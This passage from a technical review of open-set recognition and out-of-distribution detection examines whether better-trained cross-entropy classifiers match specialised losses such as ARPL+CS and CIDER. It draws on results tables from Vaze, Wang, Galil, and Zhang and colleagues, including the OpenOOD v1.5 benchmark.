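| 200 epochs and cosine schedule | 77.7 | 74.8 | 5.2 | 21% |
| RandAugment | 79.8 | 76.6 | 1.8 | 7% |
| 600 epochs | 82.5 | 78.2 | 1.6 | 6% |
| Warmup | 82.5 | 78.4 | 0.2 | 1% |
| Label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 | 4.6 | 18% |

*Accuracy and AUROC in per cent, averaged over five class splits.*

The cosine schedule lowers the learning rate smoothly instead of in sudden cuts, and the 600-epoch run restarts it twice. RandAugment is a stronger form of augmentation, and warmup raises the learning rate gradually over the first 20 epochs. Label smoothing lowers the correct class's target probability below 100% and spreads the remainder across the other classes.

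The largest step, from 57.7% to 68.9%, has the least certain cause. Vaze and colleagues attribute it to the longer training, but the two figures come from different papers, and other things may have changed as well. Neal and colleagues shrank the images to 32×32 pixels, whereas the retraining followed the settings of the ARPL paper, which used 64×64. The loss may also have differed. Neal and colleagues describe their baseline as a classifier trained with cross-entropy, but Chen and colleagues write that it used a hinge loss, a different classification loss that is sometimes hard to optimise.

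The remaining 14.1 points are easier to interpret because they come from one research group's own runs. None of them came from switching the loss to ARPL or a clustering method. The new schedule and the increase from 100 to 200 epochs together account for 37% of the 14.1 points, and label smoothing accounts for 33%.

All these shares depend on the order of the changes. Switching from MSP to MLS gained 0.7 points near the start, but only 0.3 with the full recipe, from 82.7% to 83.0%. Label smoothing came last, so its 4.6-point gain is for a network that already had long training and strong augmentation. It might have added more or less to the 100-epoch network. Two of the steps also changed the number of epochs and the schedule together, so the table can't separate those effects.

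Accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.93 across the retrained networks in the table, including a final ensemble of five that reached 84.0%. But label smoothing probably improved detection in some way besides raising accuracy. It raised accuracy by only 1.7 points and AUROC by 4.6, while the step to 200 epochs raised accuracy by 13.4 points and AUROC by 5.2. Label smoothing therefore improved AUROC about seven times as much per point of accuracy.

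Vaze and colleagues tuned the strength of the augmentation and label smoothing for accuracy on held-out images of known classes, without using the unknown classes.

### Giving ARPL the same training

Improving only the baseline would have made the comparison unfair to ARPL+CS instead. Vaze and colleagues therefore retrained ARPL+CS with the improved recipe and tuned its augmentation and label smoothing separately.

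| Benchmark | Cross-entropy, MSP, copied | ARPL+CS, published | OpenHybrid, published | Cross-entropy, MSP, improved | Cross-entropy, MLS, improved | ARPL+CS, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 98.6 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| SVHN | 88.6 | 96.7 | 94.7 | 96.0 | 97.1 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 91.0 | 95.0 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR+10 | 81.6 | 97.1 | 96.2 | 95.6 | 97.9 | 98.1 |
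| CIFAR+50 | 80.5 | 95.1 | 95.5 | 94.0 | 96.5 | 96.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7 | 78.2 | 79.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 82.5 |
| Average | 79.0 | 93.0 | 93.4 | 92.8 | 94.6 | 94.5 |

*AUROC in per cent.*

With the new recipe, ARPL+CS reached 82.5% on TinyImageNet, half a point below cross-entropy with MLS. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the difference was 0.03 points, which is too small to matter. ARPL+CS took 7.5 hours to train on each TinyImageNet split, compared with 2.5 for cross-entropy.

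The average for cross-entropy rose by 15.6 points, 13.9 from the new training and 1.7 from replacing MSP with MLS. ARPL+CS gained only 1.6 points over its published results, because its original training was much better than the copied baseline's. Most of the apparent advantage of ARPL+CS therefore came from comparing it with a poorly trained network.

The choice of detection score alone would change the conclusion. The retrained ARPL+CS leads cross-entropy by 1.7 points on average when cross-entropy is scored with MSP, and a reader might credit the loss for this, but the lead disappears when cross-entropy is scored with MLS. This fits the algebra above, since the ARPL score already contains a maximum logit and MSP is the only one of the three scores that passes through a softmax.

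Vaze and colleagues also trained networks on all of CIFAR-100 and tested them on unfamiliar images from other datasets. Here they trained both cross-entropy with MLS and ARPL+CS for 200 epochs, and cross-entropy with MLS did better on all three tests. Its AUROC was 77.7% on CIFAR-10 images, compared with 73.0% for ARPL+CS, and 83.3% on house numbers, compared with 77.9%.

Some methods still perform worse than others when trained with a better recipe. Neal and colleagues proposed OSRCI, which generates images just outside the known classes and trains the classifier to label them "unknown". Vaze and colleagues improved the training of OSRCI's classifier but not of its image generator. OSRCI's average AUROC rose from 80.8% to 86.6%, still far below plain cross-entropy with the same improvements.

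The comparison with OpenHybrid is the main one still unfinished. OpenHybrid, introduced in *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020), trains the same features for a classifier that names the known classes and a second network that estimates how densely the training images fill each part of the feature space. It treats an image in a sparsely filled part as unknown. Its published 95.0% on CIFAR-10 is higher than the 93.6% for cross-entropy with MLS, but it scores lower on TinyImageNet.

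OpenHybrid fell short of its published results when Vaze and colleagues retrained it for 600 epochs instead of the original 10,000. Its lead on CIFAR-10 might therefore come from the method or from the longer training, and nobody in this comparison trained cross-entropy for 10,000 epochs.

Vaze and colleagues also left Class Anchor Clustering, the method most relevant to tight clusters, out of their retraining because its published results were lower than those of ARPL and OpenHybrid. Miller and colleagues had reported that it gave a 15.2% increase in AUROC on TinyImageNet over other distance-based methods. Using published results to pick the strongest rival is sensible, but Vaze and colleagues' own work shows how much those results can depend on the training recipe. The ARPL results don't show how Class Anchor Clustering would do with 600 epochs and better augmentation.

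### Unknown birds, cars and aircraft

Another weakness of the small benchmarks is that the unknown classes can be very different from the known ones. In CIFAR+10, a network trained only on aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks might have to flag a bee or a porcupine as unknown. Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to test detection of new categories that differ less obviously from the known ones.

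Three of its four datasets each cover a single kind of object (birds, cars or aircraft). The bird dataset describes every species by 312 visible attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues sorted the unknown species by difficulty, based on how similar each was to its closest known species. They used the hierarchy of manufacturers and models to sort the aircraft, and class names to sort the cars. The fourth dataset is the ImageNet test with easy and hard unknown classes.

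They used a larger network here, a ResNet-50, and compared MLS with ARPL+, which is ARPL trained with the improved recipe but without confusing samples. Adding the samples took too much computation. The version with them trained for a week on four GPUs and still did slightly worse than ARPL+ on the single-object datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ARPL+ | Accuracy, cross-entropy | AUROC, ARPL+ (easy / hard) | AUROC, cross-entropy with MLS (easy / hard) |
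|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 85.9 | 86.2 | 83.5 / 75.5 | 88.3 / 79.3 |
| Stanford Cars | 96.9 | 97.1 | 94.8 / 83.6 | 94.0 / 82.2 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 91.5 | 91.7 | 87.0 / 77.7 | 90.7 / 82.3 |
| ImageNet | 78.2 | 78.8 | 79.3 / 74.0 | 78.7 / 72.8 |

Vaze and colleagues conclude that the cross-entropy baseline performs comparably to ARPL+. The averages support this and, if anything, favor the baseline, but the results vary by dataset. The two methods' accuracies are never more than 0.6 points apart, while their AUROCs differ by up to 4.8 points. Cross-entropy has a clearly higher AUROC on birds and aircraft, and ARPL+ leads by about a point on cars and ImageNet. Evidently, two networks can have nearly the same accuracy and still differ in how well they detect unknown classes.

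The ImageNet result deserves some caution because it tests the ARPL loss only as a short period of fine-tuning. For ARPL+, Vaze and colleagues took a network that had finished training with cross-entropy and trained it for ten more epochs with the ARPL loss. The baseline did not get ten extra epochs. ARPL+ raised AUROC by 0.6 points on the easy classes and 1.2 on the hard ones, but its accuracy fell slightly. Under OSCR, which also counts classification errors, the baseline scored higher on both the easy classes (67.0% against 66.3%) and the hard ones (63.4% against 63.0%).

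Detection depended more on how similar the unknown classes were to the known ones than on how many there were. On ImageNet, switching from easy to hard unknown classes lowered each method's AUROC by 5 to 6 points. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6 points.

### Does calibration explain the link?

Vaze and colleagues offer two explanations for why a better classifier might also be better at detecting unknown images. One is calibration, meaning that the network's confidence matches how often it is right. If a perfectly calibrated network assigns 80% confidence to each of 1,000 images, it classifies about 800 of them correctly. Formally, for a prediction $\hat{y}$ made with confidence $p$,

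$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

With unlimited training data, a network that reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy loss is perfectly calibrated. Vaze and colleagues reason that a network with fewer test errors is probably closer to this ideal. Its low confidence would then be a more reliable sign that its prediction is wrong, including when the input belongs to an unknown class.

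The last step of this argument is weak, because calibration is measured only on images from the known classes. A network could be perfectly calibrated on cats and dogs and still assign 99% confidence to every fox. AUROC also depends only on the order of the confidences, so squaring them all would worsen the calibration of most networks without changing the AUROC.

Label smoothing provides a rough test of whether better calibration is the main cause of the improvement. On TinyImageNet, Vaze and colleagues set the smoothing strength to 0.9, where 0 means no smoothing. Under the usual definitions, this gives the correct one of 20 classes a target of only 10% to 15%. A network that learns these targets is badly calibrated, because its confidence is very low even though it classifies 84% of the images correctly. Its AUROC nevertheless rose from 78.4% to 83.0%. Vaze and colleagues did not report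 calibration measurements, but the result is hard to explain if calibration is the main cause.

### Shorter features for unfamiliar images

The other explanation has more direct evidence behind it. It concerns the feature norm, which is the length of an image's feature vector. Without a bias term in the last layer, the cross-entropy loss for an image of class $y$ is

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} = -w_y \cdot \phi(x) + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\big(w_j \cdot \phi(x)\big)$$

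where $w_j$ is the weight vector for class $j$. If the network already classifies the image correctly, it can lower the loss by making $\phi(x)$ longer, which widens the gaps between the logits. If it classifies the image wrongly, a longer vector raises the loss and a shorter one lowers it.

For example, suppose the logits are 2 for the correct class and 0 for the only other class. The loss is 0.13, and doubling the length of the feature vector reduces it to 0.02. If the two logits are swapped, the loss is 2.13, and doubling the length raises it to 4.02, while halving the length lowers it to 1.31. Training therefore rewards long vectors for easy images and short ones for images the network is unsure about. If the network treats an image from an unknown class like a difficult training image, that image's vector will be short too.

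Vaze and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 with six known classes. At the start of training, the average feature vectors of known and unknown test images had similar lengths. During training, the vectors for known images grew much more than those for unknown images. Length alone worked well as a detection score, and MLS, which retains length information, did better than MSP.

Chen and colleagues had similarly observed that most unknown images produce features close to the origin. ARPL's reciprocal points also end up there, and its training pushes the known classes outwards. Ordinary cross-entropy training already produces some of the structure that ARPL aims for, which may be why the two methods performed so similarly.

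The test covers only one dataset and a small network, and it shows that length and familiarity are correlated, not that length causes the better detection. Testing for causation would require improving the classifier while holding the lengths fixed. The benefit of MLS over MSP also varies, from 3.5 points of AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 0.3 on TinyImageNet. MSP also depends partly on length, because longer vectors widen the gaps between logits, so the small benefit on TinyImageNet doesn't rule out length as the cause. But it does mean that most of the 25-point improvement on that dataset doesn't require a score that preserves length.

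In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer proposed a broader version of this idea, the familiarity hypothesis. It holds that networks mainly detect the absence of familiar features rather than recognising novelty itself. A fox would then stand out because it activates fewer of the features the network uses for dogs and cats, which would also make its feature vector shorter. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) supports this with experiments in which unfamiliar images became easier to detect after cropping or noise disrupted their content.

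Vaze and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network with MLS detected pure random noise less well than CIFAR-10 photographs (73.5% against 77.7% AUROC), and a stronger network showed the same pattern. This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that networks detect unknown images by their missing features, because noise contains no familiar objects and should be easy to reject. *COSTARR* (2025) offers one possible reason why missing features are only part of the explanation. Unknown images often activate features that the last layer gives little weight, so these activations hardly affect the logits.

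Hyperspherical losses discard the length of the feature vector, but their supporters could argue that tight, well-separated classes provide a different signal for detecting unknown inputs. Park, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Open-Set Recognition by Jacobian Norm of Representation*, support this theoretically by analysing how sensitive an image's features are to small changes in the image. They argue that pulling the images of a class together makes the features of known classes less sensitive, while pushing classes apart makes those of unknown classes more sensitive. This would explain how a loss computed only on known images could still separate unknown ones. But long cross-entropy training might bring the same benefit through neural collapse, so this explanation would not by itself favour a special loss.

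## Where closed-set accuracy stops predicting detection

Vaze and colleagues found a link between accuracy and detection, but Wang and colleagues, a group that includes Vaze, later reported that it depends on scale. In their experiments, OOD detection improved as accuracy rose on small datasets but worsened on large ones. If the original link held everywhere, a loss that left accuracy unchanged would probably leave detection unchanged too.

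### Opposite results at two scales

For the small-scale tests, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and tested it on six other image datasets, averaging over five runs. They compared cross-entropy, ARPL+CS and Outlier Exposure, which also uses 300,000 outlier images and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for those images. For the large-scale tests, they used a ResNet-50 with ImageNet and the bird, car and aircraft datasets from the Semantic Shift Benchmark.

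| Training data | Training | Accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, MLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy, 100 epochs | 92.27 | not reported | 85.10 |
| | Cross-entropy, cosine schedule | 95.45 | 93.41 | 94.38 |
| | ARPL+CS, 100 epochs | 92.99 | not reported | 90.18 |
| | ARPL+CS, cosine schedule | 91.02 | 93.07 | 95.05 |
| | Outlier Exposure | 94.16 | 98.57 | 98.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 78.69 | 78.73 | 79.75 |
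| | ARPL+CS | 78.86 | 81.63 | 82.43 |
| | Outlier Exposure | 77.16 | 79.60 | 79.64 |

*Small-scale results in per cent. AUROC is the average over six unfamiliar datasets.*

The positive link between accuracy and AUROC is clearest for cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, where a longer cosine schedule raised accuracy by 3.2 points and AUROC by 9.3. The link is hard to see when comparing training methods. With the cosine schedule, cross-entropy is the most accurate of the three methods on CIFAR-10 but has the lowest AUROC under MLS. On CIFAR-100, the more accurate methods do have higher AUROC under MLS, but their accuracies span only 1.7 points.

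Wang and colleagues point out a counterexample, ARPL+CS on CIFAR-10. The cosine schedule lowered its accuracy by 2 points but raised its AUROC by 4.9, and they conclude that the link between accuracy and AUROC may not hold for OOD detection. More than half of that gain came from house numbers, where AUROC rose from 79.18% to 96.36%. On all four open-set benchmarks, whichever of the same two schedules gave higher accuracy also gave higher AUROC. One plausible reason is that accuracy measures how well a network tells kinds of object apart. That ability should help it notice a new kind of object, but may have little to do with how it reacts to a picture of a digit.

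The evidence for an inverse link between closed-set accuracy and detection on large datasets is thin. Wang and colleagues state it in one sentence and give no correlation coefficient, and the plot they discuss next compares open-set results with OOD results, not with accuracy. Their large-scale tables also list the same accuracies for the cross-entropy and ARPL networks, so readers can't recalculate the relationship.

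The choice of test images might by itself produce an inverse link between accuracy and detection. Some of the large-scale tests use ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other artistic versions of known classes, or ImageNet-C, which contains blurred and noisy photographs. A better classifier may confidently recognise a painted dog as a dog, which counts as a failure if the task is to flag the painting. Zhang and colleagues' "full-spectrum" tests instead treat such images as familiar. Under that convention, the near-OOD AUROC of a cross-entropy ResNet-50 with MSP fell from 76.02% to 60.79%, because the detector confused unusual pictures of known classes with pictures of unknown classes.

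The same distinction matters for scores that use the length of the feature vector, which improved detection of unfamiliar styles much more than unfamiliar objects on Wang and colleagues' large-scale benchmark. They recommend two such scores, MLS and the energy score, because these did best across most of the tests. On the large-scale benchmark, replacing MSP with MLS on the cross-entropy network raised average AUROC from 75.54% to 77.92% for images with a changed look. ImageNet-R, one of the datasets in that average, rose from 80.53% to 86.71%. The average for new categories hardly changed, from 80.68% to 80.74%.

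### Evidence from 525 ImageNet classifiers

A much larger study found a positive link between closed-set accuracy and detection on ImageNet. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested 525 published classifiers on classes from ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that contains the standard thousand classes. They removed classes that overlap with known ones, such as "bear" when "brown bear" is known, and classes of objects that often appear alongside known ones, such as pool balls with pool tables.

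Galil and colleagues built a separate test for each network, with eleven levels of difficulty. They first measured how confident the network was, on average, about 150 images from each unknown class $c$:

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{x \in c} S_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x)$$

A high value means the network tends to mistake the class for one it was trained on. They then sorted the classes by this value and took groups of 1,000 at evenly spaced points from easiest (level 0) to hardest (level 10). They tested the network on 50 other images from each class. They designed the test this way because the images in an earlier benchmark, ImageNet-O, were chosen to fool ResNet-50, and every other network they tried did better on it than ResNet-50. At level 10, detection was close to chance. All 525 networks labelled more than half of the viceroy butterflies as monarchs, a species in the training data that looks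 almost the same.

Accuracy was the best single predictor of detection in the study. Its Spearman rank correlation with average AUROC was 0.65, and the correlation was between 0.6 and 0.73 at levels 0 to 8. Among the most accurate fifth of the networks, it dropped to between 0.34 and 0.43. Some drop is expected because these networks cover a narrower range of accuracies.

A second measure, in-distribution ranking, predicted detection better among the most accurate networks. It measures how reliably a network gives its correct predictions more confidence than its wrong ones on images of known classes. Its correlation with detection was 0.4 to 0.5 over all networks and 0.54 to 0.77 in the most accurate fifth. Among good classifiers, giving doubtful predictions lower confidence seems to matter more for detection than making slightly fewer mistakes. Part of the correlation may arise because Galil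 and colleagues used the same softmax confidence to measure both ranking and detection.

The 525 networks differ in architecture, size, training data and recipe all at once, so the correlations can't show which of these matters. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) makes this objection to earlier work in general and addresses it by keeping ResNet-50 and ImageNet fixed while comparing 56 training strategies under 21 post-hoc scores.

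Galil and colleagues partly address the problem by comparing pairs of networks that differ in one respect. Knowledge distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's output probabilities, gave the largest improvement in detection at most levels above 3. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped more than distillation at levels 0 to 3. Neither change requires a cluster-tightening loss.

### Better architectures without better detection

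In one comparison from the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, higher accuracy did not clearly improve detection. They tested a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, ViT-B and Swin-T, all trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. The transformers' accuracies were 81.14% and 81.59%, about five points above the ResNet's 76.18%. They had no clear advantage in detecting unfamiliar images across several strong post-hoc scores, although Zhang and colleagues had expected them to do better.

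They suspect that the scores suit ResNets better. The two best scores on the ResNet-50 were ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values, and ASH, which removes most of the values in a late layer. Both did much worse on the transformers. But a variant of the Mahalanobis score worked much better on transformers than on the ResNet.

Other experiments show that a score can work well on one network and fail on another. In *Open Horizons* (2025), the kNN score was close to chance on a frozen ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 52.61%, while the energy score reached 64.64%. On CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, kNN was the best of four scores at 87.95%. Galil and colleagues found that MLS did worse than MSP on most of their 525 networks but improved their best one, a large vision transformer, by 10.6%. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' general preference for MLS, though their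 work covers far fewer networks. A ranking of losses under one score could therefore change with the architecture.

Pretraining can also give a network an advantage that its accuracy doesn't reveal. For example, a vision transformer that Vaze and colleagues tested had already seen some of the "unknown" categories. The ImageNet-21k result above raises the same concern, because the unknown classes in that test also come from ImageNet-21k. Such exposure may also explain why some transformers detect unknown classes so well. The transformers that Zhang and colleagues tested had seen only the thousand known classes. They also came from torchvision, a software library whose training recipe Galil and colleagues list among those that did not produce outstanding detectors.

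Exposure can't be the whole explanation, though. Galil and colleagues found that the successful recipes included one developed for training transformers without pretraining, and that some recipes did not give outstanding results even with a similar amount of extra data. They did not identify what makes the successful recipes work.

Zhang and colleagues tested a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels on a very large image collection, against an ordinary supervised classifier of the same ViT-Base design. DINOv2 did better at classification and in every detection test, with both MSP and MLS. This fits the original link between accuracy and detection, but the pretraining images may well have included many of the objects that the benchmark treats as unfamiliar. One of the benchmark's near-OOD sets consists of 980 classes from ImageNet-21k. CLIP, used without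 any training on ImageNet, was much better than the supervised classifier at detecting far-OOD images but showed no consistent advantage on near-OOD ones.

### Training recipes that help accuracy and hurt detection

Some of the most direct evidence that accuracy is a poor proxy for OOD detection comes from changing the training method but not the architecture. Mixup, for example, trains a network on blends of two images to divide its probability between their classes. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog has a target of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Mixup made the CIFAR-10 classifier slightly more accurate but much worse at OOD detection.

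| Recipe change | Training data | Accuracy | Unfamiliar images | Score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | CIFAR-10 | 95.45 → 95.81 | six other datasets | MSP | 93.41 → 87.82 |
| | | | | MLS | 94.38 → 86.57 |
| | | | | Energy | 94.53 → 83.48 |
| RegMixup | ImageNet-200 | 86.37 → 87.25 | near-OOD | MSP | 83.34 → 84.13 |
| | | | | ASH | 82.38 → 79.38 |
| PixMix | ImageNet | 76.18 → 77.44 | far-OOD | MSP | 85.23 → 85.63 |
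| | | | | ASH | 95.74 → 92.17 |

*The Mixup results are from Wang and colleagues and the others from Zhang and colleagues. ImageNet-200 is a subset of 200 classes. All values are in per cent.*

Wang and colleagues suggest that Mixup reduces the largest feature values by spreading confidence over two classes. Consistent with this, MLS and energy, which use feature length, lost more than MSP. But the change in length is probably not the only cause, because MSP still lost 5.6 points, and ODIN, which Wang and colleagues do not count among the length-sensitive scores, lost 15.3.

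Mixup did not harm open-set recognition. Accuracy rose slightly on all four benchmarks, and average AUROC with MLS rose from 90.32% to 90.65%. As with the ARPL+CS schedules, accuracy and detection moved together when the unknown classes came from the same or a closely related dataset, but in opposite directions when the images came from other datasets.

Whether the other two recipes in the table help or hurt detection depends on the score. RegMixup, a variant of Mixup, improved near-OOD detection with MSP but lowered it by three points with ASH, on the same kind of network. PixMix, which blends training images with other pictures, had a similar effect on far-OOD detection. Zhang and colleagues still find augmentation helpful in many cases. AugMix, their best example, raised ImageNet accuracy to 77.63% and increased near-OOD AUROC with ASH from 78.17% to 82.16%.

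Adding label smoothing raised AUROC on TinyImageNet by 4.6 points in Vaze and colleagues' retraining. However, *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that label smoothing improved test accuracy but worsened OOD detection on networks trained on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Every smoothing strength worsened detection, and stronger smoothing worsened it more. The two results may differ for the same reason as with Mixup, because Vaze and colleagues measured their gain on held-out classes of one dataset.

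The choice of detection score may matter here too. *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) applies a nearest-neighbour detector to the features of networks trained with label smoothing. On a clothing dataset and a face dataset, smoothing usually improved detection, whichever layer the features came from. The paper builds on visualisations in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), which show that smoothing gathers the training images of each class into tight clusters. This clustering could make distances between features more useful for detection even if the softmax probabilities become less useful.

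Label smoothing may also damage the in-distribution ranking that predicted detection well among Galil and colleagues' best networks. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) concerns a closely related task, in which a classifier declines to answer when its prediction is likely to be wrong. Many leading image classifiers use label smoothing, so this could be one reason accuracy predicts detection less well among the most accurate models.

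A network can also gain accuracy by using the background as a clue to the object, a problem *BackMix* (2025) examines. If ships always appear on water, water helps the network recognise ships, but the network may then mistake an unknown object on water for a ship. Replacing the backgrounds during training improved open-set detection, and one version of the method did so while slightly lowering accuracy.

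### Why equal accuracy does not settle the loss question

A cluster-tightening loss could be one reason why some equally accurate networks differ in detection. This possibility weakens the argument, which Vaze and colleagues' results might suggest, that a special loss helps detection only by making the classifier more accurate.

However, most of the exceptions involve networks trained with some form of cross-entropy. Mixup and label smoothing alter the training targets, while the other comparisons change the augmentation, architecture, pretraining or score. None compares SupCon or CIDER with cross-entropy. ARPL+CS uses a different loss, but it doesn't pull each class towards a centre, and its results against cross-entropy are mixed. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.3 points behind with MSP and 0.7 ahead with MLS, and on the large-scale tests with new categories it was 2.4 points behind with MLS.

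Label smoothing comes closest to testing the effect of tight clusters, because it produces them without a special loss. Its mixed results suggest that tight clusters alone don't guarantee better detection, and that any benefit may appear only with a distance-based score. A fair test of a cluster-tightening loss therefore has to measure detection directly, on both near-OOD and far-OOD images, even when the networks' accuracies match.

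## Hyperspherical losses under the shared OpenOOD protocol

Zhang and colleagues compared CIDER and several other training methods with cross-entropy in one benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, which measures detection on near-OOD and far-OOD images. They built the benchmark because detection papers rarely used the same tests. They found no consistent pattern in the datasets used by more than 100 recent papers. They also note that some researchers had trained or tuned their methods on the same unfamiliar images they later used for testing.

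### How the benchmark works

The benchmark has four training datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K (the full thousand classes) and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset). Each has fixed sets of unfamiliar images for testing and a separate set for tuning.

| Training data | Near-OOD tests | Far-OOD tests | Unfamiliar images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 held-out classes |
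| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | the same 20 held-out classes |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 images held out from OpenImage-O |

*SSB-hard contains hard unknown classes from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, and NINCO is a hand-picked set of 5,879 images.*

For the CIFAR-10 tests, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with the known classes. They also left out two popular sets of resized images because resizing leaves artefacts that make detection trivial. Such exclusions can change a ranking. For instance, PID's narrow lead in near-OOD detection depended on a set of resized ImageNet images.

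The near-OOD and far-OOD results are each an unweighted average over the test sets in that group. On ImageNet, NINCO's 5,879 images therefore count as much as SSB-hard's 49,000.

Zhang and colleagues try a range of detector settings on the validation images and keep the one with the highest AUROC. They also use these images to choose among the versions of a network saved during training. The validation images come from one of the test datasets, but from classes that never appear in the test. That dataset is in the near group on CIFAR and the far group on ImageNet, so tuning may slightly favour near-OOD detection on CIFAR and far-OOD detection on ImageNet.

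The default network is a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs, with a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and follows a cosine schedule. Batches contain 128 images for CIFAR and 256 for ImageNet-200. When a method needs different settings, Zhang and colleagues use its official code and settings whenever possible, so the network and test images stay the same but the training recipe sometimes changes. The team trains each method three times and reports the average and standard deviation.

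The protocol differs for ImageNet-1K, where the cross-entropy network is a pretrained ResNet-50 from torchvision. For the special training methods, Zhang and colleagues use official pretrained networks where available and otherwise fine-tune the torchvision network for 30 epochs. They report only one run per method.

### CIDER against cross-entropy with kNN

Cross-entropy with kNN is the most informative baseline for CIDER, because both detectors need stored features of the training images to score a new image. The CIDER paper did not include this comparison on CIFAR-100. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results.

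| Training data | Test group | Cross-entropy with kNN | CIDER | Difference | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 90.64 ± 0.20 | 90.71 ± 0.16 | +0.07 | 0.5 |
| | far | 92.96 ± 0.14 | 94.71 ± 0.36 | +1.75 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.18 ± 0.15 | 73.10 ± 0.39 | −7.08 | 29 |
| | far | 82.40 ± 0.17 | 80.49 ± 0.68 | −1.91 | 4.7 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 81.57 ± 0.17 | 80.58 ± 1.75 | −0.99 | 1.0 |
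| | far | 93.16 ± 0.22 | 90.66 ± 1.68 | −2.50 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet-1K | near | 71.10 | 68.97 | −2.13 | one run |
| | far | 90.18 | 92.18 | +2.00 | one run |

*AUROC in per cent, with the standard deviation over three runs.*

The last column compares each difference with the amount of random variation between training runs. If two methods have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ over three runs each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

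$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{3}}$$

For near-OOD images on CIFAR-10, this gives a standard error of $\sqrt{(0.20^2 + 0.16^2)/3} = 0.15$. CIDER's lead of 0.07 points is about half of that, so the two methods are effectively tied. For far-OOD images, CIDER's lead of 1.75 points is nearly eight times the standard error of 0.22.

With many runs, a difference of two standard errors would be unlikely to arise by chance. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviations, so the difference has to be about four standard errors to be as convincing. By that standard, CIDER is better on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10 and worse on both near- and far-OOD images for CIFAR-100. The ImageNet-200 results don't settle which method is better.

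On near-OOD images for ImageNet-200, CIDER's results varied about ten times as much between runs as those of cross-entropy with kNN. *RankOOD* (2025) lists results for the individual test sets, with averages that match the benchmark's. Cross-entropy with kNN was ahead on all five test sets, by 1.0 to 3.3 points. But these results come from the same few networks, so one unlucky CIDER run could have lowered all five of its scores.

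The ImageNet-1K differences are about two points in each direction and have no measure of random variation. If CIDER varied as much there as on ImageNet-200, a different random seed could remove either difference.

The CIFAR-100 result is the most damaging for CIDER, because Ming and colleagues originally reported its largest gain on that dataset. They reported an average AUROC of 89.34%, whereas CIDER scored 80.49% on the benchmark's far-OOD images. These figures aren't directly comparable, since Ming and colleagues used a larger network (ResNet-34) and partly different test images. They also compared CIDER mainly with SupCon, which the benchmark doesn't include, so CIDER may still be better than SupCon on CIFAR-100 even though it did worse than cross-entropy here.

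CIDER looks better when the baseline is cross-entropy with MSP. It leads that baseline on far-OOD images for all four datasets, by 4.0 points on CIFAR-10, 2.7 on CIFAR-100, 0.5 on ImageNet-200 and 7.0 on ImageNet-1K. However, changing only the score on the cross-entropy network, from MSP to kNN, gains between 2.2 and 5.0 points on these images. That gain is more than half of CIDER's lead on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K, and it exceeds CIDER's lead on the other two datasets.

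The score also explains much of CIDER's weakness on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K. CIDER is 7.1 points below cross-entropy with MSP, but switching the cross-entropy network from MSP to kNN accounts for 4.9 of those points. Distance scores seem to suit far-OOD images better than near-OOD ones on this dataset, whichever loss produced the features.

### NPOS, CSI and ARPL

The next table compares CIDER with other training methods, and with cross-entropy under three scores.

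| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Cross-entropy, kNN | 90.64 / 92.96 | 80.18 / 82.40 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
| Cross-entropy, ASH | 75.27 / 78.49 | 78.20 / 80.58 | 82.38 / 93.90 | 78.17 / 95.74 |
| CIDER | 90.71 / 94.71 | 73.10 / 80.49 | 80.58 / 90.66 | 68.97 / 92.18 |
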